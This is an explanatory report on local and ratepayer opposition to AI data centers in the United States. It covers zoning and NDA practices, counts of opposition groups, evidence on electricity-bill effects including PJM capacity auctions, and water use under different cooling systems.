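# Local and ratepayer opposition to AI data centers, and whether it limits the growth of computing power

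## What is being built, who decides on it and who objects?

Data centers are warehouse-like buildings full of computers that run websites, email, cloud software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, residents and electricity customers across the United States have organized against new ones, mostly one site at a time in town halls and county planning meetings. AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, which need buildings and electric power, and most of the buildings need permission. If enough places refuse, the companies might have less computing power than they otherwise would, or the same amount somewhere else.

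### The buildings

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. People in the field measure a site's size in megawatts of electric power, not floor area. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts, while a "hyperscale" AI site can exceed 100 megawatts, which is as much power as 100,000 households use.

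The biggest sites are now more than ten times that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, which the company SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 percent. According to the same ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The data center figures are capacities, and actual consumption usually runs at 60 to 80 percent of them.

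Power is also the most convenient measure of AI compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, but more power does not always mean more compute. Epoch AI also measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By that count, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents on 824 megawatts, while the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. The amount of computing a county turns away when it rejects a 300-megawatt project therefore depends on which chips the project would have used.

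### The parties

A cloud or technology company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta is behind most large projects. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest US technology companies have budgeted a record $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centers. The company that represents a project publicly is often a specialist developer, such as Tract or Applied Digital, which finds land and power and then builds for a tenant whose name it may not disclose. Landowners sell or lease the site, and an electric utility connects it to the grid.

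A city council, township board or county commission usually decides whether a data center may be built on a site. The county association NACo (2026) stresses in its primer for officials that this authority varies by state, with some states leaving land use largely to counties and others limiting or sharing that power. States also offer their own tax breaks, issue environmental permits and regulate electricity prices.

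### From land option to construction

A project usually starts with an option, a contract that lets the developer buy a property at a set price within a set time. The option costs far less than the land, the developer can let it expire without buying, and nobody has to announce it.

Talks with officials follow, often under nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid signers from revealing the project. The sociologist Eric Bonds found that 25 of 31 local governments he surveyed in Virginia had signed NDAs for data center work, the Sun-Gazette (2026) reported. The two sides negotiate roads, water lines and taxes. A common incentive is the abatement, which generally freezes a property's taxable value for years, according to *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' explanation for local governments. The developer may promise money or public works in return. The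 Federation compared ten agreements of this kind, most of which it had to get through public records requests. Many of them run for 10 to 20 years.

Meanwhile, the developer asks the utility for power. Engineers study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the load, and the developer and utility then sign a contract on when the electricity will arrive and who pays for upgrades. Utilities generally have a duty to serve whoever asks. Virginia's legislative auditors recommended in 2024 that the state clarify that utilities may delay service but not deny it, according to the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo). Secured power makes a site valuable, but the project can still lose its zoning vote. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) quotes a developer, Maxx Kossof, on this risk: "you could have power to a site and it's futile."

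Zoning is where the public normally gets its first formal say, if it gets one. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group, sets out three routes under Virginia law and expects most other states to have similar ones:

- By-right development: the existing zoning already allows data centers. Planning staff check the plans against the written standards and must approve them if they comply. There is no hearing and no vote, and elected officials may not even know about the project.
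- A special use permit: the zoning allows data centers only case by case. Typically the locality publishes a notice, the planning commission holds a hearing, and the elected body holds another and votes. It can refuse, or it can impose conditions whether or not the developer agrees.
- A rezoning: the zoning does not allow data centers, so the developer asks the locality to change it. The hearings are much the same and the elected body can refuse, but in Virginia any concessions have to come voluntarily from the developer.

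A data center's approval route affects what review it gets. Under the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), for example, localities must require a site assessment before approving a rezoning or special permit for a facility of 100 megawatts or more. The rule doesn't apply to by-right projects, which need neither approval.

Building permits and state or federal environmental permits mostly come after the local vote. The law center considers them much harder for residents to influence, because the officials are further away and the project already has momentum. The center has an interest in getting people to zoning hearings, but an academic study is consistent with its view. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a University of Oslo study of 2,191 projects, notes that permits give the developer rights under the rules in force when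 officials issue them. Projects still awaiting permits may be protected too. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers in March 2026, it let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules.

Residents have their best chance to say no to a project between the day they first hear of it and the zoning vote, and that period can be short. In the 15 counties where Miklian found that local reporters had given the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was 12 days. Levy reported that state, county, city and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, had known about a proposed campus for a year. Documents showing its full extent came out days before a rezoning vote in October 2025.

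Residents of Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, had little chance to object to a data center before it was approved. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), Applied Digital signed NDAs with members of the state's economic development agency in December 2024 and with a state-created local board in January 2026. Residents had heard rumors toward the end of 2025 but could not get answers. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion. Few people could have known there was anything to object to, because the state did not announce the project, a $3.6 billion campus that will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, until May. Angry residents filled a town hall in June, and by late August earthmovers were clearing the site.

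### Why electricity customers have a stake

An electric utility usually has a monopoly on the wires in its area, so a state commission sets what it may charge. The commission first works out the revenue the utility needs in a year, which is the sum of operating costs, taxes, depreciation and a permitted percentage return on the value of the utility's plant and lines (the "rate base"). It then divides that sum among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, partly by how much each class adds to peak demand, and turns each share into prices. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data center, with a 7 percent return and a 40-year life. In the first year customers owe $70 million in return and $25 million in depreciation, or $95 million before taxes and upkeep. If the commission assigns the whole sum to the data center, other customers pay none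 of it. If it splits the sum by peak demand and households make up 40 percent of the peak, they pay $38 million. The data center's payments can also lower other customers' bills by spreading the cost of the old grid over more sales. In many states power plants recover their costs through wholesale markets instead, so new demand can also affect everyone's bill through wholesale prices. Ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay these regulated prices, can therefore have a reason to object to a data center a hundred miles away.

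### The opponents

Most opposition groups start small. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early survey by a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, describes informal groups of neighbors that form around one proposal and work through petitions, letters and public comment. In Hermantown one of them was Rebecca Gramdorf, who learned of the campus from a newspaper, feared for her six-acre vegetable farm and ordered 100 yard signs. (Farmers are on both sides of these fights, since it is often farmland that the developer wants to buy.)

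Established organizations bring staff and lawyers, including local chapters of the Sierra Club and consumer advocates such as Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition. Bryce Gustafson, an organizer at the Citizens Action Coalition, told Levy that he had not seen bigger local pushback in the state in 16 years. National groups joined later. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups. She also reported that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a data center in Utah, claimed that Chinese money funds national opponents, but experts told her there was little evidence for this.

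The opposition comes from both parties. Data Center Watch found that 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects under consideration in their districts were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Large projects tend to be in Republican states, so the difference does not mean that Republicans are more hostile to them. Republicans are somewhat more likely to criticize tax breaks, and Democrats environmental damage.

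Opposition has also spread well beyond people who live near data centers. Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to an advisory firm's survey that Fortune covered in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed local officials and others that year, and they described a recent change from specific complaints, such as noise, to blanket opposition. One interviewee in local government called the national movement "largely misinformed or uninformed."

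Data Center Watch found at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states by March 2025, and S&P Global cited a count of at least 188 later that year. Data Center Watch's 2026 report, *Data center opposition has consolidated*, counted 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, by the end of March 2026. The growth is surely real, but the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. The first count covered only the 28 states where the big technology companies had large projects in the works, and it included groups fighting power lines or power plants. The counts are also weak evidence of how many members each group has or whether it wins.

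### Main events since 2023

- June 2023: voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recall two port officials who supported a $100 million data center. The new board cancels it in July.
- November 2024: voters in Warrenton, Virginia, remove the town council members who backed an Amazon data center.
- December 2024: Virginia's legislative auditors publish JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study of the largest data center market in the world.
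- October 2025: Microsoft lists community opposition and local moratoriums (temporary halts on new projects) among its business risks in a securities filing.
- March 2026: Microsoft says it will stop using NDAs with local governments, a first among the major technology firms, according to the trade publication Bisnow.
- June 2, 2026: voters in Monterey Park, California, ban data centers from the city, the first local ban in the country to pass by popular vote.
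- July 14, 2026: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, orders the first statewide moratorium on data center permits.
- September 2026: Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, backs a statewide moratorium and pauses new projects on state land. Local officials tell OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) that projects already planned near Boardman will probably go ahead.
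- October 2026: Miklian's count of local restrictions reaches 603, in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026.
- November 3, 2026: voters take the restrictive side on all 42 data center questions that Miklian identified on local ballots.

### Three possible outcomes

Opposition may have slowed the growth of AI computing, so that the country, or the world, has less AI compute at a given date than it would have had otherwise. It may have changed where data centers are built, with developers building about as much as they would have anyway but in places that resist less. Or it may have had no measurable effect on either, for instance because the refused projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, money or tenants.

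A project can also be both moved and delayed. If a county refuses a 300-megawatt campus and the developer opens it two counties away a year late, total capacity is 300 megawatts lower for that year, unless the company finds replacement capacity elsewhere in the meantime.

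## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills?

The complaint about bills has the widest reach of any against data centers, because it doesn't depend on living near one. It was also a reason for the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House issued and seven large technology companies signed in March 2026. Economists who compared the states found that data centers slightly lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024, while the independent monitor of the country's largest electricity market attributes $29.4 billion of charges for 2025 to 2029 to data centers. Both findings can be right, because a new customer pushes prices down in one way and up in another. The net effect depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has.

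### How one new customer changes the price

A data center can raise or lower the average price of electricity, depending largely on how much it adds to sales and to fixed costs. Fixed costs are the spending on wires, substations and power plants that stays about the same however much electricity customers use.

Suppose a utility has $1 billion in fixed costs and sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity each year. Fixed costs come to $100 per megawatt-hour, and fuel and other variable costs add $40, so the average price is $140. A data center drawing about 230 megawatts around the clock then adds 2 million megawatt-hours to annual sales.

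| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | $140 |
| It requires $100 million of new fixed costs | $1,100 million | 12 TWh | about $132 |
| It requires $200 million | $1,200 million | 12 TWh | $140 |
| It requires $400 million | $1,400 million | 12 TWh | about $157 |
| The utility spends $100 million, then the data center leaves | $1,100 million | 10 TWh | $150 |

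The break-even point is $200 million because that equals $100 per new megawatt-hour, the same as existing customers already pay toward fixed costs. The last row shows the risk that worries regulators most when a developer's plans are uncertain. States including Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long contracts from very large customers to reduce this risk.

The table keeps the variable cost at $40, which favors the data center. In a wholesale market, the operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour, including those that existing customers were already buying. In the $100 million case, a rise in the wholesale price from $40 to a little over $48 would eliminate the saving. A utility that owns its plants is less exposed because it pays for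 the extra fuel but doesn't pay its existing plants a higher price.

### The national evidence through 2024

Simple comparisons between states show little evidence that data centers raised prices. In Virginia, data centers use more than 20 percent of all electricity, yet prices rose at about the average rate between 2019 and 2024. But these comparisons can mislead because developers choose where to build. If developers prefer states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, data centers will seem to lower prices even if they have no effect. Data centers will seem to raise prices if developers prefer utilities that connect customers quickly and those utilities also spend more on their grids.

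*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects where data centers are built but has no other connection to electricity prices. The variable is the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which typically run along interstates, and present-day electricity prices couldn't have influenced the 1947 plan. Because highways also affect population and economic output, the study controls for both.

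The economists first predicted each state's data center capacity from its planned highway mileage, together with its population, output, household electricity use, region and the year. They then tested whether utilities in states with more predicted capacity collected more or less money from households for the same electricity use. The data cover the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, when developers added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity, not counting cryptocurrency mining.

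By one estimate, each 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

The study is better evidence that data centers did not raise household prices than that they lowered them. One reason is that highway mileage, the study's instrument, predicts data center capacity only moderately well. The F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8 in the preferred version, and economists commonly want at least 10. A test that remains valid with a weak instrument still rules out a price increase. But when Watten and his coauthors restricted the data to 2019 through 2024, where the instrument is much stronger (F = 21.6), the effect was half as large. Regressions without the instrument gave effects close to zero when they compared each state with itself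 over time or with others in its region, and so did a version based on year-to-year changes. Watten and his coauthors think the benefit takes time to appear.

They also calculate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average residential customer's price by 6 percent. That figure applies the larger estimate, from the full decade, to the growth of the last five years. The estimate from those five years alone would give about 3 percent. (The paper describes the growth as 160 percent, but the 1.6 in its data is a difference in logarithms, which means that capacity grew nearly fivefold.)

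Two further weaknesses are harder to quantify. First, a state's 1947 highway mileage never changes, so the method can control for differences between regions but not for every lasting difference between states. States with long highways may also have more scattered customers or rougher terrain, which affect the cost of a grid. Second, electricity markets cross state lines, so if a data center in Virginia raises prices equally in Virginia and New Jersey, comparing the two states shows no effect. The study tests for effects on neighboring states, but the instrument is so weak there (F below 1) that the result provides almost no evidence.

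Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which gain from selling more power. But they warn that "future supply constraints could reverse the effect," and list several that already exist: a backlog of orders for gas turbines, shortages of transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. The finding also depends on the new demand lasting. If utilities build for data centers that never arrive or soon close, they will have to recover the cost from fewer sales, as in the last row of the table above.

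The study also does not measure effects on the national price of natural gas. Watten and his coauthors expected these to be small, since generating electricity for data centers used only about 2 percent of the gas consumed in the US in 2024, and gas exports link the US price to a much larger world market. They note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has weakened that link, because export terminals are now running at capacity.

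Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, which looked at total electricity demand instead of data centers. Between 2019 and 2024, a 10 percent increase in a state's demand was associated with an average price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, after inflation. Their explanation is that most of the growth in utility costs came from repairing and replacing existing wires, which utilities had to do regardless of demand, so higher sales spread the cost over more kilowatt-hours.

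The two studies differ on who benefited. Watten and his coauthors found larger savings for households than for businesses. In the Berkeley study, the link between demand and price was smaller for households and no longer statistically significant. Wiser and his coauthors suspect that regulators have divided costs in ways that favored large commercial customers. Neither study settles the question, which matters because an average price can fall while households pay more.

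### Capacity prices in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for about 66 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts that year's highest demand, adds a reserve, and accepts plant owners' offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough capacity. The last offer accepted sets the price for every plant accepted. Since owners can't build many new plants in the time available, a modest rise in the demand forecast can produce a very large rise in price.

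That happened in the auction for the year beginning June 2025. The prices, totals and reserves below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The estimates in the fourth column come from S&P Global and the trade publication Utility Dive, which reported figures from PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics. The 2026/27 figure is the monitor's total for the first three high-priced auctions minus the amounts for the other two.

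| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Attributed to data centers | Reserve bought (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | about $7.3 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
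| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

If its supplier bought all its capacity in the auction, a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $21 a year for capacity at the 2024/25 price and about $237 at the 2028/29 price. Many suppliers buy only part of their capacity there. As PJM points out, utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price on that part of their supply, so the totals overstate what customers pay.

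A price cap agreed between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has held down the price in the last three auctions, so the falling amounts in the fourth column do not mean that data centers matter less. PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 for most of its territory and a total $13.3 billion higher, though plant owners might have made different offers without the cap. The cap saves customers money now, but PJM thinks it can also discourage investment in new plants.

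The monitor's estimates cover both current data centers and the growth in PJM's forecasts, and most of the money is for data centers that do not exist yet. In the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt facilities, according to Utility Dive. Over the first three high-priced auctions, forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion. If a county refuses a campus that a utility included in its forecast, customers may already have paid for part of it.

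PJM missed its reserve target for 2027/28, which its *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* attributes to both a surge in data center demand and supply-chain problems. New supply has been slow to arrive. In the latest auction, the demand forecast rose by 1,375 megawatts, largely because of big new customers, while new plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 megawatts. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes part of the delay to obstacles outside the market. It adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how fast data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

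PJM also changed how it measures the reliability of power plants, starting with the 2025/26 auction. The new method gives plants less credit than the old one did, which accounts for part of the drop in the capacity on offer. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis blame most of the increase on the auction's design and errors in PJM's model of supply and demand. They put the cost of the errors at $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's.

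This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. The monitor asks what the auction would have cost without data centers, with PJM's existing plants and rules, while Boswall and his coauthors ask what it would have cost with the data centers but better rules. In a tight market, removing either problem lowers the price sharply, so both answers can be large and they shouldn't be added together. The monitor's figures are good evidence that data centers raised PJM's capacity prices by billions of dollars, but they don't show that the rise was unavoidable, or what the price would have been if plant owners had expected less demand and built or closed different plants.

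The recent increase started from a low price. Capacity cost $164.77 in the auction for 2018/19, nearly six times the 2024/25 price. Per megawatt-hour of electricity used, capacity cost about $14 in both 2010 and 2018 and about $13 in 2025, according to David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), a compilation for state consumer advocates. The cost did not clearly exceed the old peaks until 2026, when it was around $19 through July. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

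### The rest of the wholesale cost

Capacity also accounts for less of the recent increase in PJM's wholesale costs than energy does. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the total wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour at $55.52 in 2024 and $82.67 in 2025. Of the $27 rise, about $17 was for energy, $9 for capacity and less than $1 for transmission. Higher fuel costs accounted for 58.5 percent of the increase in the energy price, while electricity use across PJM grew by only 3.4 percent.

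Costs rose again in 2026, averaging $116.53 per megawatt-hour from January through July, up from $79.57 in the same months of 2025. Energy again accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. A severe winter storm pushed the January average to $191. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) also criticizes a pricing rule. When a line would be overloaded and no available plant can relieve it, PJM adds a penalty to the market price, by default up to $2,000 per megawatt-hour. These penalties accounted for 45 percent of the rise in the real-time energy price in the first half of the year. The monitor believes PJM triggered many of them wrongly by lowering the rated limits of its lines.

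The monitor estimates that data centers added $10.48 to the cost of a megawatt-hour through the capacity market in those seven months, or 9 percent of the total. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount. The 9 percent excludes any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices, so their full effect on wholesale costs was probably larger (Utility Dive, 2026). On May 26, 2026, overloaded lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster of facilities in northern Virginia, set off the penalties for several hours. Still, so much of the 2026 increase came from fuel and a winter storm that most of it should not be attributed to data centers.

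Transmission has so far played a small part. Its cost rose from $3.59 per megawatt-hour in 2001 to $17.73 in 2024, mostly before the AI boom, and by another 4.5 percent in 2025. New lines take years to build, and customers pay for them over decades, so the cost of connecting today's projects will come later. According to Utility Dive (2026), the monitor calls the effect of data centers "significant and irreversible" through May 2028, the end of the period its estimates then covered, and expects new transmission to add considerable further costs for other customers.

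A model of Texas suggests how the costs might divide in a market with no capacity auction, where scarcity raises energy prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Texas grid with 371 announced projects added, with 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68 percent of the increase coming from wholesale prices and 32 percent from transmission.

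The model illustrates both mechanisms. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when Zhou and colleagues let developers build new gas plants near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when they exempted the data centers from sharing transmission costs, which other customers then had to cover. These projections assume that every announced project opens. Developers often announce more than they build, so the real effect by 2030 will probably be smaller.

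### What customers have paid

Retail prices have risen much less than wholesale prices in PJM. The average US retail price rose 29 percent from 2019 to 2025 but only 3 percent after inflation, and was still 6 percent below its 2010 level in real terms, according to *Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026). The average share of income that households spent on electricity was close to its lowest on record, though slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024. But many households still face hardship, with a third spending more than 5 percent of their income on electricity.

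It also conceals large differences between states. From 2019 to 2024 inflation-adjusted prices fell in 31 of the 48 contiguous states and rose in 17, mostly on the West Coast and in the Northeast. The increase was largest in California, at 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the main cause there was wildfires, which forced utilities to spend heavily on prevention and insurance. The Berkeley researchers identified several other causes that have nothing to do with data centers:

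- Storm damage. The charge that Maine's largest utility adds for storm recovery grew from about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2020 to 1.8 cents in late 2024.
- Natural gas. In the ten states most exposed to gas prices, the spike after Russia's invasion of Ukraine added about 0.9 cents between 2021 and 2023.
- Rooftop solar. Owners of panels buy less from the utility, which leaves other customers to cover more of the fixed costs. Where solar grew by 5 percent of total sales, average prices rose by about 1.1 cents.
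- State requirements to buy renewable energy, which added roughly 0.4 cents in the states where utilities had to buy more than the market would have supplied anyway.

Homeowners whose bills have gone up since 2019 may therefore be wrong to blame data centers, particularly outside PJM. Within PJM, the evidence that data centers raise bills became much stronger in 2025. Wiser and colleagues treat the region as an exception to their finding and cite New Jersey, where the state's regulator said that households faced 20 percent bill increases driven by capacity prices. Boswall and his coauthors also put the rise in PJM residents' bills at about 20 percent.

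More of the wholesale increase will reach households later. In many states where customers can choose their supplier, those who stay with the local utility pay prices set at auctions one or more years earlier. This delay protects them at first, but their bills can keep rising after wholesale prices have stopped rising.

### Why the findings differ

The clearest difference is timing. The national study's data end in December 2024, before PJM's first expensive capacity year began in June 2025. For 2023/24, PJM bought a reserve of 20.3 percent when it needed 14.9, so existing plants could largely supply a new data center. For 2028/29, it needed 20 percent and could buy only 14.7, though part of the higher target reflects PJM's new way of assessing reliability. Watten and his coauthors' own theory predicts different effects on prices in these two situations. While there is spare capacity, meeting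 new demand costs little more than the fuel. Once there is none, customers must also pay for new plants, and if companies can't build those quickly, the owners of old plants collect higher prices for the same output.

The effect on bills also depends on the region. Where a utility owns its plants and can add to them, a state commission can have the utility charge new equipment to the customer that needs it. In PJM, customers across the region pay the capacity auction price, and much of that money goes to plants that opened long before the data centers came. A data center can also lower the cost of local wires per megawatt-hour while raising the price of capacity, and household bills include both.

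The last difference is between the average price and the price that one group of customers pays. The data center in the example that requires $100 million of new fixed costs also uses $80 million of fuel a year, so it adds $180 million to the utility's costs, or $90 for each megawatt-hour it buys. If it pays more than $90, other customers gain. If it negotiates a rate of $80, they pay about $142 instead of $140, even though the average price over all sales falls to $132. In the $400 million case, the data center would have to pay $240 to leave other customers no worse off. Many utilities now set special terms for very big customers, called large-load tariffs, which are meant to bring what those customers pay closer to the costs they add. These tariffs protect other customers better from the cost of wires and substations than from higher wholesale prices, which rise for everyone whatever the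 data center pays its own utility.

A single local refusal can do little to lower wholesale electricity prices. Every zone in PJM paid the same capacity price in the 2028/29 auction. If a developer moves a rejected project from Pennsylvania to Ohio, the project still adds about as much to PJM's demand, and the people who defeated it still share the cost. Even canceling the project may not lower the price soon. The auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement and the price reached its $325 cap, so removing one 300-megawatt campus would have slightly reduced the shortage without changing the price.

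## Do the complaints about water, noise, air, tax breaks and secrecy hold up?

Data centers can raise electricity prices for people a hundred miles away, but most other complaints come from people who live closer, and their merit depends heavily on the site. Data centers use a tiny share of the country's water, but Google's use nearly 40 percent of the water in one Oregon city. Air pollution is usually a minor problem at sites that run on grid power but can be serious at sites that burn their own gas. The complaint about secrecy is the easiest to confirm, because companies defend the practice more often than they deny it.

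### Water

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a city's pipes. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other customers of public water systems consume about 12 percent of theirs. The problem therefore looks bigger when measured by consumption. The paper projects that if data centers keep using water at their 2024 rate per unit of computing, they will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from public systems in 2030, but 4 to 7 percent of consumption.

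National totals are small so far. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates that data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023, or about 17.4 billion gallons. A document published by the Nevada Legislature compares data centers with leaking city pipes, which lose about 2,500 billion gallons a year. (The comparison flatters data centers a little, since much of the leaked water soaks back into the ground.)

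Power plants consume water too, and the laboratory estimated that generating data centers' electricity consumed nearly 800 billion liters, 12 times what the centers consumed on site. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that this indirect use is the larger problem and that new cooling systems can bring on-site use close to zero. Few companies publish how much water is used to generate their electricity. Meta does, and its indirect use in 2024 was more than 20 times its direct use, according to Latitude Media.

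The estimate for power plants is much less certain than the one for cooling. The laboratory multiplied data centers' electricity use by the average water consumption of their regional grids, about 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour, which includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) modeled which Michigan power plants would produce more if a data center opened. It left out reservoir evaporation, because a reservoir loses about as much water whether or not the data center exists. Its results work out to about 0.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour. Michigan's mix of plants explains some of the difference, and the method probably explains some too.

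### The trade between water and electricity

A town can ask a developer to use less water, but the developer may then need more electricity. A data center has to move the heat from its chips outdoors. Evaporating water does this with little electricity, while an air-cooled chiller needs more to run its compressors and fans. "Closed-loop" cooling, which companies often promise at hearings, recirculates the liquid that carries heat away from the servers, but the building still has to release that heat. Han and colleagues describe a new site that has a closed loop but has still secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling on the hottest days.

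Alston and colleagues calculated annual water use for a hypothetical site near Detroit with 200 megawatts of computing hardware. The volumes below are converted to gallons and rounded.

| Cooling system | Electricity (TWh) | Water on site (million gallons) | Water at power plants (million gallons) | Total (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 1,700 | 1,180 | 2,890 |
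| Hybrid: outside air when cool and dry, water otherwise | 2.76 | 850 | 1,050 | 1,900 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 60 | 1,560 | 1,620 |

Switching from water cooling to air cooling cuts on-site water use by 97 percent and total water use by 44 percent, but raises electricity use by 32 percent. The town saves water, but communities near the power plants lose some, and the grid has to supply more power, which can raise bills where capacity is short. The hybrid system uses the least electricity because outside air does some of the cooling with little power, even though Michigan's humidity allows this on only a quarter of days.

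These numbers probably overstate the electricity penalty at a modern AI site. Alston and colleagues chose worst-case values for the two chillers, and their air-cooled site draws about 2.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. Han and colleagues found that the same ratio averaged 1.11 for five of the largest operators in 2024. They also cite a company with two Nevada sites. Over the year, the site that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity per unit of computing than the other. The gap is wider in hot weather. One company says that evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana campuses will cut demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

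### Where water is short

A water utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, so a data center that uses little water over a year can still be difficult to supply. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center typically uses 3 to 10 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers combined. The request for one Wisconsin site was 700,000 gallons a day, although its expected average is about 23,000.

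Many utilities don't have that much to spare. By the same estimates, 100 megawatts of computing cooled by evaporation generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on a peak day. In the last federal survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. A developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, where a water authority representative said "we just don't have the water." The county expected to raise rates by 33 percent over two years to pay for new capacity, unless it found outside money. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often choose sites south of Atlanta, where the state considers water sources too small to supply much to cities and industry.

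Developers sometimes pay for the upgrades. In Virginia, one operator is expected to cover roughly $300 million of water works for a single campus. Even with funding, though, finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

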